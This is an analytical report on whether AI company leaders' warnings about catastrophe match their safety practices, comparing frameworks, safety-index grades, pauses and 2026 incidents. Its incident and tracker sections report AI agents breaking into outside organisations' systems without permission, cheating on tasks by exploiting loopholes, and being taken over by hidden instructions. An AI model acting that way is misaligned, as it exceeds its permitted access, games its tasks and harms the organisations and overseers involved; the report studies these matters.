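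This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says and that the companies did not invent the idea. It doesn't establish Alexander's claim that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside, because a list of worried outsiders can't show that the two groups worry at the same rate. Hinton is also an awkward example of an independent expert, since he had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned. And Amodei's history isn't evidence about other executives. Altman had also expressed his fears early, but according to Hong he first argued that regulation would hinder AI companies and later adopted Amodei's position.

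People can benefit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Kehoe probably believed in his threshold for lead, and the lead industry paid him for forty years. A company's warnings are poor evidence of danger if it would issue them whether or not it believed them. In that case, it makes more sense to listen to people who lose money by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. But resignations get more news coverage than contented employees, so we can't infer from a few dozen departures what most of the staff think.

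Coxon's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are hype, since he accused the companies of saying too little about how powerful their products are. Builders in the earlier cases did not advertise their products as deadly either, and the makers of leaded petrol and CFCs said theirs were safe. AI may be different because investors will pay for power that would alarm ordinary customers, but a company could also impress investors by promising to cure diseases.

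Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its present harms, in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but those people were still more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This is fairly strong evidence about readers, but it doesn't cover legislators, who have time for only a few bills and may have to choose which risks to address.

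The theory about favourable rules is the hardest to dismiss. DuPont and the airlines of the 1920s had commercial reasons to support regulation. Huang suspected that the AI companies wanted to be "relieved of the laws we do have". He may have been thinking of competition law, because rivals who agree to slow down together could be breaking it.

But CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer, and flying was dangerous. A company can have a selfish reason to give an accurate warning. Its motives matter more in deciding which rules to adopt, because a company that sincerely fears a danger may still propose the safeguard that costs its rivals most. Companies' reassurances can be self-interested too, and call for the same caution. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026 (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*,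 2026), so a slowdown in AI would have threatened most of the company's revenue.

### What governments did with the warnings

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language that September while praising voluntary rules, and critics of the industry later complained about it.

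The American government was less receptive in 2026. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The push for speed did not come from voters. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

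Builders' warnings may have contributed to that mood, but the public had other reasons for it. AI agents run by OpenAI and other companies had broken into outside computer systems that summer. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports a poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and only 33% of human extinction. If executives' talk of extinction were the main influence on public opinion, the last figure would probably be closer to the others.

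On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce the agreement.

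The accord overlaps with Amodei's proposal to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies, but it does not require anyone to slow down. Nvidia and Meta signed it even though Huang and Zuckerberg had just argued against a slowdown. Since the least worried companies were willing to sign it, it probably requires little of them. It may still be useful if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. The timing suggests that the warnings helped bring it about, but the summer's break-ins and the polls would have put pressure on the White House anyway.

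In September 2025, before the warnings of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal testing before release and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. In October 2026 lawmakers were still considering what action to take, if any.

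DuPont's change of position in 1986 had more effect on policy than the warnings from AI's builders, partly because the CFC industry's opposition to limits had depended on its companies agreeing. AI's builders disagreed openly, so senators could quote Huang and Zuckerberg against new laws or Amodei in favour of them.

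## AI companies compared: stated concern and safety practice

If acknowledging a danger leads to safeguards, AI companies whose leaders call the risk grave should behave more safely than those whose leaders play it down. Researchers have graded the companies' written safety rules, and a series of incidents in 2026 showed how several companies act when their own systems do something dangerous. Companies with worried leaders mostly get better grades for their written rules, but the differences in conduct are much less clear.

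### Safety on paper

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored their frameworks for the research group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The researchers scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and makes decisions about risks. One is whether the company states how much harm it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it covers it partially, and up to 100% for an exemplary answer. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

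Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and none described a process for finding kinds of danger nobody had yet thought of.

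The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written rules. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, such as model testing, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Grades convert to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

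| Company | Its leader's public view | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% chance that things go very badly | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | AI may be the greatest threat to humanity | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Extinction risk should be a global priority | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No need for an industry-wide slowdown | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons | 16% | F (0.65) |
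| Nvidia | 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 (Huang, who has since resigned) | 16% | Not in the index |
| Mistral | Plays down extreme risks, according to the index | No framework | F (0.33) |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies took the top three places in the index. Three companies picked at random from the nine in the index would take those places one time in 84. Their frameworks averaged 29%, compared with 16% for the other nine frameworks. Mistral came last in the index and had not published the framework it promised. Cohere's framework left out the danger of AI acting on its own because the company thought the research was too immature.

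The main exception is xAI. Elon Musk has warned about AI's risks, but the panel found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. If xAI is counted among the companies with worried leaders, four companies picked at random would rank at least as high as that group about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Nvidia is an exception in the other direction. Its framework scored the same as xAI's overall and higher than Google DeepMind's on governance (23% against 12%). Stelling and colleagues also gave it a high score for building awareness of risk into daily work. Perhaps Nvidia already had such routines because it was a large company that had sold hardware for decades, regardless of its chief executive's views on extinction risk.

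The index gives companies some credit for expressing concern, so its link with leaders' views is partly circular. Its indicators include public engagement with extreme risks, endorsement of a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a response to the institute's own survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and those four took the bottom four places. Responding would have earned them credit and given the panel more evidence. Mistral objected that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

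A framework's text is also a poor guide to a company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues' method would score a careless company with a detailed document above a careful one that published little. They cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They checked only whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

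The index's panel concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' business practices or positions on legislation, so their stated commitments were an unreliable guide to their conduct.

### Models that broke into outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. The details below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

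| Company | Whose systems its models entered | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, which it did not name | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and published the result on 30 July |
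| Meta | One company | In August, Meta blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test by an outside security firm |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them |

Anthropic did best on disclosure, because it found its incidents by searching its own records. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only when a newspaper asked, although Hassabis had signed the same extinction warning as Amodei. But Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted the search as much as Anthropic's own attitude did.

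The four companies that reported break-ins are also the top four in the safety index. These companies build very capable models and test them for hacking, which gives the models both the skill and the opportunity to break in. A company will have no break-ins to report if its models are too weak to carry one out or if it never checks for them. The overlap therefore does not mean that good safety practice causes break-ins.

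Suppose two companies each had ten such incidents. One searched nearly all its records and found nine, while the other searched a tenth of its records and found one. The more careful company would look nine times as dangerous. For the same reason, the construction companies that left most of their injuries out of the official records looked safer than they were.

Some incidents may never be traced to a company. In September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

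### Pauses and delays

Stopping work is better evidence of concern than a statement, because the company usually has to give something up. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also kept a large training run on hold until late that month. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in training contacted an outside system without permission. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

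These were real sacrifices, but they followed incidents that had already brought the company bad publicity. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the week of 19 November. Shelving the earlier model may therefore have delayed the company by little more than a month.

Anthropic said its own delay was a precaution. On 30 November Amodei announced that the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company continued to sell its existing models.

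Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

It is less clear whether the delay cost Anthropic's owners anything. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after his announcement. If investors had expected the delay to do serious damage, the price should have fallen. They may have thought the delay would protect the company from an accident or harsher regulation, or they may have been reacting to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If the delay made the company more valuable, the decision to delay is weaker evidence that the company's leaders are sincere, but the rise in value would be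 good news for anyone who wants other companies to delay too.

Meta also delayed its Muse agent, so leaders who disagreed about pacing took fairly similar steps with their own products. This is more consistent with Zuckerberg's faith in market pressure than with the idea that fear of catastrophe makes leaders cautious.

### Promises to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had a lasting alternative.

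A promise to stop is most useful when the company would rather continue. In November Anthropic could choose a delay that it thought it could withstand, but that choice does not bind it to stop when stopping would be ruinous. Promises that depend on competitors also tend never to take effect. If each of three companies will pause only when the other two do, none will start a pause, even if all three sincerely favour one. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but no company had committed to going first.

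Anthropic's defence is that if it alone stopped, less careful companies might take the lead. Amodei also argues that a leading company focused on safety can raise standards for the rest. This argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but any company could believe that about itself.

Some people who know the company well reject the defence. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. According to Zvi, Coxon has pledged to donate his equity in the company. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

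Several safety researchers argue that Anthropic has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic has said it will try 14 days, which is far short of what he recommends.

However, resignations and protests are a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic attracted people who worry about AI, so it was likely to have more employees who would resign in protest. Those employees also have a public promise they can hold the company to. A company that never hired such people or made such promises could have fewer resignations and protests without being safer.

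### Following the rules and failing anyway

Two 2026 papers apply lessons from past disasters to AI developers and suggest that a company could complete all its safety procedures and still cause a disaster. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to gradually accepting warning signs, as NASA did. They identify four pressures in the cases of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX.

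| Pressure | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | Engineers had to prove Challenger unsafe to stop the launch | People who want to delay a model have to win the argument against those who want to release it |
| Past success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
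| Divided knowledge | At Three Mile Island, important information did not reach people who could act on it | Safety staff may find a problem but lack the authority to stop a release |
| Weak oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own tests |

These pressures can increase risk without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a company releases a model only if it is at most 10% riskier than the last one. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times what it was at the start, even if every release complied. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry in a similar way.

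Interviews at IBM show the first pressure affecting ordinary product development. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers who build AI agents and had tried to make them safer. The developers readily described how an agent could break its rules or damage the systems it used. But they gave risks to the product's performance or its customers priority over wider harms such as job losses and loss of privacy. They hesitated to add safeguards that would delay the product or reduce its value.

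The safeguards the developers did use often limited an agent's ability to act by itself, which was much of what made it useful. The developers all came from one company and may have been more aware of risk than most, because the researchers recruited people who had worked on risk. Even so, they ranked the dangers they acknowledged by what mattered to the business.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, start from systems safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to how people, machines and incentives interact. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Passing tests may be necessary for a model to be safe, but the tests can't show how it will behave once people use it.

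One program helped to decide which American patients should receive extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias, but they did not see that their measure of illness was hiding it.

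Kroll and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, in which staff follow risk management procedures for their own sake. They recommend senior staff with responsibility for safety, rewards for habitual critics, and honest reviews after near misses. Most AI companies lack some of the basic structures these measures would require. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and that seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own safety advisory group.

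The two papers disagree with some of the industry's critics about which dangers matter. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of extinction from future AI, partly because it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. By their standard, much of the concern AI's leaders express is misdirected. But they also blame past disasters on people's limited imagination about what could go wrong, which is a reason to be careful about dismissing a danger because it hasn't happened yet.

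Both papers are more convincing about how a company could fail than about how likely failure is. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases can't show how often such pressures end in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same pressures in every industry it covered, including aviation and health care. If every industry has them, their presence in AI companies doesn't help predict which companies are heading for disaster.

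How a company responds to unexpected events may be a more useful sign. NASA kept flying after it found damaged O-rings, but OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI and its rivals start treating such break-ins as a routine part of testing, they will resemble NASA much more closely.

### What a fairer comparison would need

There are too few leading AI companies to separate the effect of their leaders' attitudes from the effects of other differences between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have leaders who worry about AI's risks, but they also have more money for safety teams than most of their rivals, and their more capable models give them more cause for concern. All the companies face the same competition, which may push them towards similar behaviour however careful they are. If so, leaders' attitudes could make little visible difference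 in this industry even if they would matter a great deal in a less competitive one.

One improvement is to run the same tests on every company's models. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that does this, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results. The first test measured how often a model cheated by exploiting loopholes in a task. The second measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it read.

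| Company | Cheating on tasks | Falling for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google's best |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | |
| Nvidia | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

The low scores for OpenAI and Anthropic and the high scores for Nvidia fit their leaders' stated levels of concern. xAI's scores do not fit this pattern. Google did very well on one test and very badly on the other, though with different models. Anyone can download and run Nvidia's model, and such models were generally easier to manipulate, so Nvidia's business model may explain its scores better than its leader's opinions do. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it has developed other benchmarks with Nvidia.

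Tests like these compare products rather than companies' decisions. To compare incidents fairly, outside auditors would have to search the same share of each company's records and report the number of break-ins per million test runs, grouping models of similar ability. Anthropic's review found one affected organisation for every 47,000 runs, but that figure is of little use for comparison until its rivals count in the same way.

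Auditors may soon be able to do this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that three proposals in Congress would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. But the results will be hard to compare if each company decides what its auditor may see.

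Following one company through a change of attitude, as with DuPont, would also help. Nvidia could provide such a case if Huang's successor takes a different view of the risks.

Researchers can also record what companies promise and check later what they did. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Unless the company publishes its standard before then, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it ended the delay because it met that standard or because it no longer wanted to wait.
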